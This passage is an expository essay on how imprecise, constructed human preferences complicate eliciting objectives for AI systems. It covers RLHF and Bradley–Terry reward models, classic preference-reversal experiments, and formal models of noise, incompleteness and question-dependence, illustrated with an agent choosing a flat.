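# Eliciting imprecise human preferences to specify the objectives of AI systems

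## What preference elicitation assumes

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants by asking questions or observing choices. An AI system that acts on someone's behalf needs an objective, and people can seldom write theirs down in full. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) traces the field's best-known training method to this difficulty, explaining that developers turned to human judgements because they wanted systems to do things nobody could specify as a formula. Annotators may compare a system's outputs during training, or the system may put questions to the person it works for during use. Both approaches assume that the answers report preferences the person already had. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that behavioural scientists have been finding reasons to doubt this for sixty years.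 People give opinions they do not hold, and they often form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

Someone who has just taken a job in a new city asks an AI agent to find a one-bedroom flat and reserve it. The agent narrows the search to two flats that differ only in rent and distance from the office. The near one costs £1,500 a month and is 20 minutes away, and the far one costs £1,200 and is 50 minutes away. Even this ordinary request leaves the choice open. The near flat saves 30 minutes a journey for an extra £300 a month, or £10 a month for each minute. If a minute off the journey is worth more than that to the tenant, the agent should reserve the near flat, and if it is worth less, the far one. Whichever flat it reserves, the agent acts as though the tenant's figure is on one side of £10. It could guess the figure from what other tenants do, or it could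 ask, but the tenant may never have thought about what a minute is worth.

### Preference and utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to somebody, concerns value, and ranks one thing against another. Someone who likes a nearby flat therefore has a preference only if they judge it better than something else, such as a flat farther away.

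Decision theorists, who study what makes such judgements consistent, usually start from the relation "at least as good as" and require it to satisfy two axioms, completeness and transitivity (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Decision Theory*, 2015). *Completeness* requires that, for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. A tenant with complete preferences can rank every pair of flats on the list. *Transitivity* requires that if the near flat is at least as good as a middle one (say £1,350 and 35 minutes), and the middle one is at least as good as the far one, then the near flat is at least as good as the far one.

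Both axioms are open to dispute. Whether completeness holds depends on what we mean by a preference. If a preference is just a disposition to choose, the tenant's preferences are automatically complete, because the tenant has to live somewhere and will pick something. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists see a preference as a judgement that explains the choice. On that view, the tenant's preferences may be incomplete, because the tenant may have no judgement about some pairs of options. Many of these theorists deny that rationality requires a judgement about every pair.

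The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump argument. A tenant who strictly prefers the near flat to the middle one, the middle flat to the far one, and the far flat to the near one should be willing to pay some fee, say £50, for each swap to a preferred flat. After three swaps, the tenant is back in the original flat and £150 poorer. Critics reply that different features can stand out in different comparisons. If the tenant thinks mainly about the journey when comparing one pair and mainly about the rent when comparing another, it is less obvious that the three preferences must be transitive.

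The two axioms matter because they determine whether a utility function can represent a person's preferences. A *utility function* assigns a number to each option so that one option gets a higher number than another exactly when the person prefers it. For a finite list of options, such a function exists if and only if the person's preferences are complete and transitive, so no utility function can represent a ranking with a gap or a cycle.

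These numbers represent only the order of the tenant's preferences, so scores of 3, 2 and 1 for the near, middle and far flats mean the same as 300, 2 and 1. An agent that has to take risks needs more information. Suppose it can either sign for the middle flat today or apply for the near one, knowing that the landlord could turn the tenant down and that only the far flat would be left by then. To decide, it needs to know how strongly the tenant prefers the near flat to the middle one, relative to the middle one over the far one. The standard way to measure this, which goes back to Ramsey and to von Neumann and Morgenstern, is a lottery. If the tenant finds a gamble between the near and far flats exactly as good as the middle flat when the chance of getting the near one is three in four, then the middle flat has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where the far flat is 0 and the near flat is 1. This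 second kind of utility function fixes the relative sizes of the differences between options, though its zero point and unit remain arbitrary.

For flats, an agent might use an even simpler formula, utility = −rent − *w* × minutes, where *w* is the value of a minute. At *w* = £12, the near flat scores −1,740 and the far flat −1,800, so the agent would choose the near flat. The formula is appealing because *w* is the only number to elicit, but it assumes that a saved minute is worth the same whatever the rent, which need not be true.

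Preference elicitation also assumes *procedure invariance*, which means that equivalent ways of asking give the same ordering of options. Suppose the agent asks which flat the tenant wants, and the tenant picks the near one at £1,500. Then *w* is at least £10. If the agent instead asks what rent would make the near flat exactly as good as the far one, and the tenant says £1,450, then *w* is £250 divided by 30 minutes, or about £8.30, and the agent should reserve the far flat. The two questions are logically equivalent, but the agent would reserve a different flat depending on which one it asked. A related assumption, *description invariance*, is that the tenant's ranking does not depend on how the options are worded. For example, the ranking should be the same whether the agent describes the time saved as half an hour each way or as five hours over a five-day working week. Slovic notes in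 *The Construction of Preference* that a person's preferences cannot be represented as maximising a utility unless both assumptions hold. People do violate procedure invariance in experiments, and Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) found in *The causes of preference reversal* that this is the main cause of preference reversals, in which a person chooses one option but puts a higher price on the other.

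### How comparisons become a training signal

The most influential use of elicitation in AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements, typically by showing an annotator two responses to the same request and asking which is better, and use them to train a reward model, a second model that gives any response a numerical score. Finally, they have the language model produce many responses, score each with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT. Today it is one part of a longer process called post-training, which also includes training on worked examples and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Developers still use RLHF where no answer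 key exists, such as for judging tone or deciding which of two poems is better.

The step from comparisons to scores usually relies on the *Bradley–Terry model*. It supposes that each response has an underlying strength and that the choices people make reflect those strengths with some noise. If *s*(A) and *s*(B) are the scores of two responses, the chance that an annotator prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*s*(A) − *s*(B))))

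which is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Let A score 2 and B score 1. The difference is 1, and the formula gives a 73 per cent chance that the annotator picks A. A difference of 2 would give 88 per cent, and equal scores 50. Only the difference counts: scores of 102 and 101 give 73 per cent again. Training runs the formula backwards. Developers know the choices and adjust the reward model until the choices they observed become as probable as possible, so if annotators favour A over B three times in four, and nothing else bears on the two responses, the fitted gap between them comes out at about 1.1.

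Scores of this kind always imply complete and transitive preferences, because any two numbers can be compared and their ordering is transitive. The preferences of the people who supplied the comparisons may be neither. If an annotator prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, once each, the best-fitting scores are equal, so the model assigns a 50% chance to each choice and the cycle is lost. Gaps in preferences can be lost even earlier, when the comparisons are collected. Lambert describes some of the early work on language models as using an eight-point scale, from strong preference for one response to strong preference for the other. The scale had no midpoint, so annotators with no view about a pair had to favor one response anyway. The developers then reduced the eight grades to better or worse before training. A reward model's output therefore always looks like the utility function of someone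 with orderly preferences, even when the annotators' preferences were cyclic or incomplete.

### Three views of what an answer reports

How to interpret this depends on what an answer is evidence of. Tversky and Thaler (1990) illustrate three possibilities with a story about baseball umpires. If people are like the first umpire, who calls pitches as he sees them, their answers are imperfect readings of something real, like body temperature. If they are like the second, who calls pitches as they are, they know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. If they are like the third, who insists that "they ain't nothing till I call them," being asked creates their preferences. Each possibility has a different consequence for *value learning*, which means inferring an AI system's objective from human choices, ratings or statements.

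If people know their preferences directly, each answer settles one comparison for good, and value learning is mostly a matter of extending those answers to options the system has not asked about. Our tenant then has an exact *w*. If the agent starts out knowing only that *w* lies between £0 and £32, each well-placed choice between two flats halves that range, and five choices narrow it to £1. If the tenant later contradicts an earlier answer, either somebody misread a question or the tenant has changed their mind.

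On the body-temperature view, there is still an exact *w*, a *latent preference* that exists before the question and causes the answer, but the answers scatter around it. If the true figure is £12 and the tenant's answers fall a few pounds either side of it at random, the average of many answers will be close to £12. Averaging doesn't remove bias, however. If questions about rent lower the figure by £3 every time, the average of a thousand answers will be very close to £9. The system therefore needs a theory of the errors as well as many answers. Bradley–Terry is one such theory, in which mistakes are random and become more common as the options get closer in value.

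According to Ghafouri and colleagues, standard RLHF implicitly assumes that each annotator has a preference about the responses, that the task captures that preference, and that pooling the annotators recovers the true signal where they disagree. They consider this a fair approximation when annotators share an understanding of what they are judging, hold stable views on it, and answer through an interface that does not distort those views. Many comparisons between a plainly good response and a plainly bad one probably meet these conditions. They worry about relying on these assumptions for judgements of harm, political neutrality or emotional support, which are also the judgements that matter most for alignment.

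If the last umpire is right, the tenant has no *w* until somebody asks. The £10 or more implied by the choice and the £8.30 implied by the matching rent then both come from sincere answers, and neither is a mistaken estimate of some earlier figure. It is hard to say what their average would measure. The choice of question also helps determine the objective, so an agent that asks only about rents may end up pursuing a different objective from one that asks only about journeys. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) draws the strongest conclusion from this. It argues that most work on alignment treats preferences as fixed targets to infer, whereas elicitation itself influences how preferences form, and that designers should take responsibility for where a system's influence leads people over time. This is a theoretical proposal, and one can accept its premise about elicitation without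 fully accepting its conclusion.

Tversky and Thaler judged that the research on preference reversals fitted the third view best. Their verdict still allows that people have some preferences before anyone asks. The tenant surely disliked high rents and long journeys before the agent said anything. If the near flat were £1,200 and the far one £1,500, the tenant could choose the near one without constructing a preference. But the tenant may have had no rate for trading one dislike against the other, and the agent needed that rate. Robert Nozick, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, made the same point about deliberation in general: "Reasons do not come with previously assigned weights." Even a constructed answer, then, can give a system some information about which considerations a person takes seriously. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a partial signal and distinguish it from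 a *non-attitude*, an answer given by someone who holds no view on the matter.

The error view and the construction view are also harder to tell apart than the umpires suggest. Both predict that people will contradict themselves, and both can accommodate answers that shift with the form of the question, since a defender of latent preferences can always call the shift a bias. But an answer can only be biased if there is a correct figure for it to depart from. When two thermometers disagree, a better thermometer can settle the matter, but it is unclear what could settle the value of the tenant's *w*. The correct figure might be the one the tenant gives after a year of commuting, or the one they still give after an evening's careful thought, and these could differ too.

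Some economists would set this question aside because they take preferences to be just patterns in what people choose, with no hidden cause to look for. This view does not help the agent, which has to reserve one flat but has found a different pattern for each way of asking.

Suppose, finally, that the agent asks fifty questions in varied forms, and that after the first dozen the tenant's answers agree with one another and point to £9 a minute. The tenant may have valued a minute at £9 from the start, and the early answers may have been noisy readings of that value. Or the tenant, tired of wavering, may have settled on a rule of thumb around the twelfth question and applied it ever since, and would have settled on £13 if the agent had begun by asking about journeys instead of rents. The fifty answers can look identical in the two cases. The central question for anyone who wants to build an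 objective out of answers is whether more questions bring a system closer to a preference that already existed or only make the person more consistent.

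## How a preference is constructed while a question is answered

Asking more questions brings a system closer to an existing preference only if the errors in the answers cancel out. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic had reason to think that some errors don't. They had found that people rely mainly on the probabilities when choosing between gambles, but mainly on the sums of money when pricing them. They reasoned that they could therefore design two gambles such that a person would choose one but ask a higher price for the other.

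### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tried this on 173 male undergraduates. In one pair of bets, the "P bet" offered a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The "$ bet" offered a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. On average the two bets pay almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94.

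Each student first picked the bet he would rather play from each pair. After about an hour of other work, he saw the bets again one at a time, imagined that he owned a ticket to play each one, and named the lowest price at which he would sell it. A student with a settled view of what the two bets in a pair were worth to him should have asked more for the one he had chosen.

The students chose the P bet about half the time. In 83 per cent of those cases they later asked a higher price for the $ bet, and 127 of the 173 students did so in every pair where they had chosen the P bet. In contrast, 144 students never made the opposite reversal, choosing the $ bet but asking a higher price for the P bet. Indifference doesn't explain the pattern. The students rated the strength of each preference on a four-point scale, and their ratings averaged close to 3 and were just as high for the choices they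 later contradicted.

Simple random error does not explain the reversals either. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a model in which a student truly prefers the P bet with probability *p*, this preference is the same in both tasks, and errors occur at one fixed rate in choosing and another in pricing. They could then calculate *p* from how often each combination of answers occurred. For the first experiment, *p*(1 − *p*) would have to equal 0.295, which is impossible because it is never more than 0.25, its value when *p* is one half. Even with *p* at one half, the model implies that the two kinds of reversal should be equally common. In fact, 42.5 per cent of paired answers combined a choice of the P bet with a higher price on the $ bet, and 3.1 per cent combined a choice of the $ bet with a higher price on the P bet. A model with lopsided errors could fit these figures, but it would leave unexplained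 why people err upwards when they price long shots.

A second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, gave a clearer idea of what people attended to. When choosing, they tended to avoid the bet with the larger possible loss, but the difference in losses had no such effect on their prices. The larger the $ bet's prize was relative to the P bet's, the more people priced the $ bet above the P bet (a correlation of 0.55 across the pairs), while their choices hardly varied with the relative size of the prizes (−0.03). This time Lichtenstein and Slovic asked for buying prices, which people set lower than selling prices. People therefore overpriced the $ bets less, and the share of P-bet choices that ended in a reversal fell to about half.

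In their third experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic tried to rule out carelessness. They tested 14 students individually, let them play the bets on a roulette wheel, and paid them winnings of up to $8. After a student named his price for a bet, a spin of the wheel produced an offer. If the offer was at least as high as his price, he sold the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise he played it. Under these rules, a student does best by naming exactly what the bet is worth to him. If he values a bet at $4 but asks for $6, he will miss a $5 offer that he would have been glad to take. He gains nothing by asking for more, because the offer, not his asking price, determines what he receives for the bet.

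Each student made every choice three times and named every price three times, with a reminder of his earlier answers before the final round. Eleven of the 14 still reversed, and six of them did so in every pair where they had chosen the P bet.

The experimenters then tried to talk the eleven into changing their answers. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more did so only when the experimenter described a money pump, in which he could sell them the $ bet at their own high price, swap it for the P bet they preferred, buy that back at their own low price, and start again. The last two refused to change anything. One student explained that he had looked at the odds when choosing and at the size of the prizes when pricing, "which gave me two different perspectives on the problem."

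Students in a laboratory may not be practised gamblers, so Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment at the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas and published the results as *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1973). Slovic gives the figures for one typical pair of bets. The P bet offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The $ bet offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. A chip was worth 25 cents, and each bet paid 9 chips on average. The gamblers chose the two bets about equally often, but they put the higher selling price on the $ bet about 88 per cent of the time. Those who had chosen the P bet still put the higher price on the $ bet 87 per cent of the time.

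These results threatened economics more than psychology, because economic theories assume that a person's choices and prices come from the same preferences. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, the economists Grether and Plott (1979) described their own experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics." They listed thirteen objections and possible artefacts, including that participants might have behaved oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. They offered special incentives, allowed people to say that they were indifferent, controlled for task order and changes in participants' income, checked whether people were inflating their prices as a bargaining habit, and ran the sessions themselves. The reversals remained, and incentives even seemed to make them stronger, although later work has questioned the measure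 used in that comparison.

To strengthen the incentives, Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel raised the face value of the payoffs, and Reilly put the money on a desk in front of the participant. Reilly found somewhat fewer reversals than Grether and Plott had, but still a substantial number. Collins and James (2015) describe reversals as robust to Grether and Plott's variations. They credit Cox and Grether with later reducing them, which required a market setting with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

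### Why a price and a choice weigh things differently

A reversal can occur because people's preferences are circular or because their prices do not match their choices. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman separated these possibilities by adding a cash option. Suppose someone chooses the P bet over the $ bet, but prices the P bet at $4 and the $ bet at $6. The experimenters then ask the same person to choose between $5 in cash and each of the bets. Someone who takes the $5 over the $ bet has overpriced that bet at $6. Someone who takes the P bet over the $5 has underpriced that bet at $4. A person can do both. The only other pattern is to prefer the $ bet to the $5 and the $5 to the P bet. Those two choices agree with the prices, but they form a circle with the original choice of the P bet over the $ bet.

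According to Slovic, only 10 per cent of the reversals were circular, while overpricing of the $ bet accounted for nearly two thirds. Theories that explain reversals by giving up transitivity, such as those of Loomes and Sugden and of Fishburn, would therefore account for only a small share of them. "Overpricing" here means only that the price is too high to fit the person's choices, not that the choices show the true preference and the prices are mistaken.

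Slovic, Griffin and Tversky proposed *scale compatibility* to explain why people overprice the bet with the large prize. They suggested that a feature of an option gets more weight when it is in the same units as the answer. A prize in dollars converts directly into a price in dollars, but people tend to make too little allowance for the probability because using it takes extra mental work. Being asked for a price may also draw their attention to the sums of money.

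If this is right, reversals should become rarer when the prizes are not money. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky gave the same participants some bets with cash prizes and some with prizes such as a dinner for two or a week's pass to all the cinemas in town. The reversal rate was 41 per cent for the cash bets and 24 per cent for the others. Schkade and Johnson found further support when they recorded how long people looked at each piece of information on a computer screen. People who reversed spent a significantly larger share of their time on the payoffs when pricing than when choosing, while people who did not reverse showed little difference.

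Compatibility effects also occur without risk. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman offered people either $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. People chose the sooner payment 74 per cent of the time. But when they named the smallest immediate sum they would accept in exchange for each payment, they valued the later one more highly 75 per cent of the time. More than half of the responses were reversals.

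Reversals still occurred at a rate of 24 per cent, and these may be partly due to how people choose as well as how they price. Slovic had found a clue to this in 1975, when he asked people to adjust pairs of options until the two were equally good, for example two typists who differed in speed and accuracy. In a later session, he had them choose between the options they had made equal. If the options were equal, the choices should have been roughly random, but people tended to take the option that was better on the more important dimension.

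In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) turned this into a general hypothesis, the *prominence effect*, that people give the more important attribute more weight when they choose between options than when they match them (fill in a missing value to make two options equally good). One of their problems compared two road safety programmes. Programme X would save more lives than the other, but at a higher cost per life saved. When asked to choose, 67 per cent of participants chose X.

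Other groups saw the same problem with one of the four figures missing and filled it in to make the two programmes equally attractive. Their answers imply which programme they would choose. For example, a participant who wrote a cost for programme X below its actual $55 million should prefer programme Y at the actual cost. By this measure, only 4 per cent favoured X. A government would therefore have found clear support for the life-saving programme if it had asked the public to choose, but almost none if it had used matching.

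*Contingent weighting* means that the rate at which people trade one attribute for another depends on the kind of response they have to give. If the journey matters most to the tenant, a minute would be worth more in a choice than in a matching question, and the tenant could sincerely give both of the conflicting answers about the near flat. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic suggest that people choosing can often get by with the simple rule of taking the option that is better on the most important attribute. The rule is easy to apply and to justify to others. It doesn't help someone produce a figure, so people answering a matching question have to think about amounts.

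Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, found the same contrast across a wider range of tasks. People favoured the option that was better on the most important attribute more often when they chose, or said how strongly they preferred one option, than when they matched options or gave monetary values. Results for rating scales fell in between. An AI developer can therefore get different preferences from the same annotators about the same responses, depending on whether they compare two responses or rate each separately.

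Prominence and compatibility can also favour different options in the same comparison. Irwin, Slovic and colleagues asked people to choose between cleaner air and a better computer, and to put a cash value on each. They expected people to favour cleaner air when choosing, because people can give nobler reasons for it, and the computer when pricing, because people already associate computers with prices. They found that 41 per cent of respondents chose cleaner air but put a higher cash value on the computer.

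Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) reported data that did not fit contingent weighting. They proposed that people keep the same impressions of probabilities and payoffs but combine them differently when rating a gamble than when pricing it, rather than changing the weights. They found that, under certain conditions, attractiveness ratings behaved like a sum of the two impressions and prices behaved like a product.

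A made-up example shows how this could produce a reversal. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, a person rates the P bet 0.9 for its probability and 0.2 for its payoff, and the $ bet 0.3 and 0.7. Adding gives 1.1 for the P bet and 1.0 for the $ bet, so the P bet is more attractive. Multiplying the same ratings gives 0.18 for the P bet and 0.21 for the $ bet, so the $ bet gets the higher price.

If Mellers and colleagues are right, a value-learning system that knew the rule behind each kind of answer could in principle work back from ratings and prices to the same underlying impressions. Those impressions would be a real latent quantity of the sort that value-learning researchers hope to find. But the system would still have to combine them somehow in order to act, and the person has used two rules that rank the bets in opposite orders.

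### The order in which reasons come to mind

Weights describe the result of thinking about an option, but not what the thinking consists of. Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan addressed this with *query theory*, which they developed in *Aspects of Endowment* (2007) to explain why people usually demand more to give up an object than they would pay to get it. They looked at how sellers and buyers arrive at their prices. The more common explanation is that owning an object makes it more valuable to its owner, or that giving it up feels like a loss.

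Query theory holds that people form a judgement by asking themselves a series of questions, such as what reasons there are for having an object and what reasons there are against it. It also holds that they take these questions one at a time, and that earlier questions bring up more and richer answers, partly because people's capacity for thought is limited and partly because the reasons already in mind make new ones harder to think of. In this account, a seller starts with the reasons for having the object and a buyer with the reasons against it. They could know the same facts and still arrive at different prices, because each has thought of more reasons on one side.

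To test this, researchers ask people to list their thoughts in the order they occur. They calculate a score by taking the median position of the thoughts that lower the object's value, subtracting the median position of those that raise it, doubling the result and dividing by the number of thoughts. If somebody lists two thoughts that raise the value and then two that lower it, the median positions are 1.5 and 3.5, and the score is 2 × 2 / 4 = 1. The reverse order gives −1. Sellers scored 0.62 on average and buyers 0.26. The difference is in the predicted direction, but buyers also tended to list the thoughts that raise the value first, which fits the theory less well.

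Changing the order of people's thoughts provides stronger evidence. When the experimenters had sellers think first about the object's drawbacks, or had buyers think first about its attractions, the gap between selling and buying prices shrank or disappeared. Such a large effect of order is hard to explain if ownership alone raises the object's value.

The same thing could happen to the tenant. If the agent asks how much extra rent the tenant would pay to live 30 minutes closer to work, the tenant may think first of what else the money could buy. If the agent instead asks how much cheaper a flat would have to be to make up for an extra 30 minutes of travel, the tenant may think first of crowded trains and late dinners. Query theory predicts that the tenant will put a higher value on each minute when answering the second question, even though the agent has provided no new information in either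 case.

### Attribute values that shift towards the emerging choice

The accounts so far treat people's views of the separate attributes as fixed and describe how people combine or recall them. Dan Simon, Keith Holyoak and colleagues found that these views can change during a decision. They explain this as *constraint satisfaction*, in which a person settles a difficult decision by bringing the considerations into line with each other. For example, a short commute counts in favour of the job that offers it, and as that job begins to look better, a short commute comes to seem more important, which makes the job look better still. The process ends when one option is clearly ahead, even if the options were close at the start.

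In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences* (2008), Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues asked 28 students to imagine looking for a first job in marketing. Before they knew of any offers, the students rated how desirable they would find various features of a job. They also rated, from 0 to 8, how much weight they would give to salary, holidays, the commute and the type of office.

The students then received two job offers. One company offered an 18-minute commute and a private office, but paid $600 less than the industry average and gave little holiday. The other paid $800 more than the average and gave better holidays, but had a 35-minute commute and a cubicle. The offers were about equally attractive, and 57 per cent took the better-paid job. After choosing, they rated the features again.

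Whether they chose the short commute or the money, the students had come to find the good features of their chosen job more desirable and its bad features less of a drawback. Their views of the rejected job had changed in the opposite direction. The weight they gave to the dimensions on which their chosen job was worse fell from 5.7 to about 4.6, while the weight they gave to those on which it was better rose only from 5.7 to 5.9, a change too small to be statistically reliable. The students seem to have resolved the conflict mainly by playing down what they were about to give up.

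The shift in ratings appears to be part of how people reach a decision, not just a way of justifying one they have already made. This experiment alone cannot establish that, because the ratings came after the choice. But in several earlier experiments, Simon, Holyoak and colleagues took the second set of ratings before people had committed themselves, and found that most of the shift had already occurred. The shift was also short-lived, disappearing within a week.

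This makes a natural way of checking an answer less reliable. An agent that sees the tenant leaning towards the near flat might ask how much the journey matters, hear that it matters a great deal, and become more confident that the near flat is right. But the tenant may be giving the journey more weight because they are already leaning towards that flat. The two answers would then not be independent evidence, and if the tenant had begun to lean towards the far flat, their answers might have been just as consistent in its favour. Asking about the journey before showing the tenant any flats avoids this problem, although the tenant then has to judge how much the journey matters without knowing what is on offer.

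### What people bring to the question

The psychologists who developed the idea of constructed preferences apply it only to some choices. Slovic applies it to options that are "important, complex, and perhaps unfamiliar," such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. Somebody who has ordered the same coffee every morning for ten years can presumably just remember what they like. Grether and Plott came close to the stronger claim that people have no stable preferences at all when they wrote that the reversals suggest "no optimization principles of any sort lie behind even the simplest of human choices."

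Even in these experiments, people constructed only part of their preferences. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman define a reversal by assuming that everyone prefers more money to less, and nobody has objected that their participants made this preference up on the spot. They also found only a small share of circular patterns, which suggests that people mostly rank options consistently when choosing, even when their prices imply a different ranking. In query theory, the reasons that matter come from memory, and someone asked to think first about an object's drawbacks can list only those they know or can work out. How much each consideration counts varies much more in these experiments than whether it counts for or against an option.

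Baruch Fischhoff, in *Value Elicitation* (1991), described a range of positions on how much of an answer people already have when they are asked a question. At one end is the view that people have *articulated values*: they already know what they want on almost any topic, and the asker only needs to put the question clearly. At the other end is the view that people have only a few *basic values* and must derive an answer to any specific question from them. Between the two is the view that people have stable views about parts of a question and have to work out the rest.

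Deriving an answer from basic values is a kind of inference, so it can go wrong. A person may overlook a relevant value or misjudge how well an option would serve a value. As a result, two people with the same basic values could give different answers, and so could one person on two different days.

People are more likely to have articulated values when the subject is familiar and matters to them personally, because they have had time and a reason to think about it. They are also more likely to have them when the decision involves few trade-offs, when the things being traded are similar enough to compare, and when they have lived with the consequences. Someone facing a new kind of decision with uncertain results is more likely to have only basic values, as is someone whose roles conflict, such as a parent asking for longer hours at work.

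The casino experiment suggests that familiarity has to be fairly specific. Its participants had come to a casino to gamble, yet most of those who chose the P bet priced the $ bet higher. Gamblers get plenty of practice choosing bets, but hardly any naming a price at which they would sell one. The participants may have had something close to an articulated preference when choosing between bets, but improvised when pricing them.

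An interviewer can go wrong by misjudging where a person falls on this range. If the person has only basic values, a quick question may produce a precise figure that depends heavily on how the question was worded, and the interviewer will record it as something the person already believed. Someone with an articulated view needs much less help, and walking them through every consideration may talk them out of an answer they had good reason to give.

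These differences can arise over the same decision. A person who has travelled on one railway line for ten years may know quite precisely what they would pay to live three stops closer, because they have turned down flats over it. The tenant is new to the city and has to work out a figure while the agent waits.

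## Three ways in which a preference can be imprecise

Suppose the tenant, when pressed, says that a minute off the journey is worth about £10 a month. The tenant may have an exact value and be reporting it with random error. Alternatively, every value from £5 to £15 may seem equally reasonable to the tenant. Or the tenant may use one value when choosing between flats and another when naming a rent. These are all imprecise preferences, but they need different treatment. Collecting more answers will average out random error, but it won't narrow a range that the tenant has no reason to narrow, or show which of two values the agent should act on.

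### Error, a range of values, and a value for each question

*Noise* means that a person has one fixed utility function, *u*, and makes errors in applying it. The chance of choosing A over B is then

P(A over B) = F(*u*(A) − *u*(B))

where F rises with the difference in utility and equals one half when the difference is zero. In AI research the most common version is *Boltzmann rationality*, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain. It makes the chance of a choice proportional to e^(β*u*), where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is zero, choices are random, and as β grows, the person picks the best option almost every time. For two options this gives the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model, with β folded into the scores. If a minute is worth £12 to the tenant, the near flat comes out £60 ahead of the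 far one, and with β at 0.02 the tenant picks it 77 per cent of the time.

*Incompleteness* means that a person has a set U of admissible utility functions and no grounds for choosing among them. In that case,

the person prefers A to B if and only if *u*(A) > *u*(B) for every *u* in U.

An incomplete preference can still be definite about most of the flats on a list. For the tenant, any value from £5 to £15 a minute is reasonable, so the 30 minutes saved by the near flat are worth between £150 and £450. The near flat costs £300 more. Some of the utility functions favour it and others favour the far one, so the tenant has no preference between them. But if the far flat cost £1,400, the near one would cost only £100 more, and every function would favour it.

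*Dependence on the question* means that a person has a different utility function, *u*_q, for each way of asking, *q*:

when answering a question of type *q*, the person ranks A above B if and only if *u*_q(A) > *u*_q(B).

Procedure invariance fails when two of these functions rank the options differently, as they do for a tenant who values a minute at £12 when choosing and about £8.30 when matching rents.

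A person's preferences can be noisy, incomplete and dependent on how the question is asked, all at once. An agent could separate noise from dependence on the question by asking each type of question many times. Noise would make the answers vary within each type, while dependence would leave a gap between the types' averages that remained however many answers the agent collected. Incompleteness is harder to detect, because a person who has to choose will pick an option even if they can't rank them.

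### The small-improvement test

A tenant who is indifferent between two flats and a tenant who cannot rank them may both shrug when the agent asks which is better. Philosophers distinguish the two cases by making one option slightly better. Suppose the landlord cuts the near flat's rent from £1,500 to £1,490. An indifferent tenant should now prefer it, because the two flats were equally good and this one has improved. A tenant with an incomplete preference may still be undecided. The journey time saved is worth between £150 and £450 to this tenant and now costs £290 in extra rent, so some of the utility functions still rank the near flat first and others the far flat. All of them, however, rank the near flat higher at the lower rent than at the original one.

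The test also works with choice rates. Call the near flat A, the far flat B, and the near flat at the lower rent A+. Suppose over many occasions a person picks A over B half the time, A+ over A 98 per cent of the time, and A+ over B still half the time.

Bradley–Terry scores can't reproduce this. Since the person picks A and B equally often, *s*(A) must equal *s*(B). For the person to pick A+ over A 98 per cent of the time, *s*(A+) must exceed *s*(A) by ln(0.98/0.02), or about 3.9. But then it also exceeds *s*(B) by 3.9, so the model predicts that the person will pick A+ over B equally often. Changing β or replacing the logistic curve with some other F doesn't help, because A+ must have the same choice rate against A and B as long as their scores are equal.

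If a developer fits the model anyway, using a hundred answers to each of the three questions, the best-fitting scores put B midway between A and A+, about 0.72 from each. The fitted model predicts that the person will pick B over A 67 per cent of the time, and A+ over B equally often. It therefore ranks the far flat above the near one when the near one costs £1,500 and below it when the near one costs £1,490, although the person chose each flat half the time in both cases.

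This does not prove that the person's preferences are incomplete, because they could be complete but change over time. Suppose the tenant's value for a minute varies from day to day and is equally likely to be anywhere between £5 and £15. The tenant picks A over B whenever the value is above £10, which is half the time, and picks A+ over B whenever it is above about £9.67, which is 53 per cent of the time. It would take thousands of answers to tell 53 per cent from 50. The tenant also picks A+ over A every time, apart from occasional mistakes, because the two flats have the same journey and A+ is cheaper.

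This model fits because a change in the value of a minute affects A and A+ equally. On a day when time seems more valuable, both gain the same amount relative to the far flat. Bradley–Terry in effect gives each option its own independent error, so it cannot represent the values of two similar options changing together.

Economists call models of this kind *random utility* models. Agranov and Ortoleva (2017), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, use a version by Gul and Pesendorfer, which for two options is

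P(A over B) = μ({*u* in U : *u*(A) > *u*(B)})

where μ gives the probability that each utility function applies on a particular occasion. The set U can be exactly the same as in the formula for incompleteness. The difference is that a person with incomplete preferences has all the functions in U at once, while a person with changing preferences has one at a time. If a tenant who can't rank the flats settles a forced choice by whichever consideration comes to mind, the answers will look just like those of a tenant whose values change. Forced choices alone therefore don't establish that a preference is incomplete.

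### Choosing differently on purpose

The two explanations predict different results when someone asks the tenant the same question three times in a row. If the tenant's values shift with mood or circumstances, they should hardly change in a few seconds, so the tenant should give the same answer each time. Agranov and Ortoleva tested this with 80 students at the University of California, Los Angeles.

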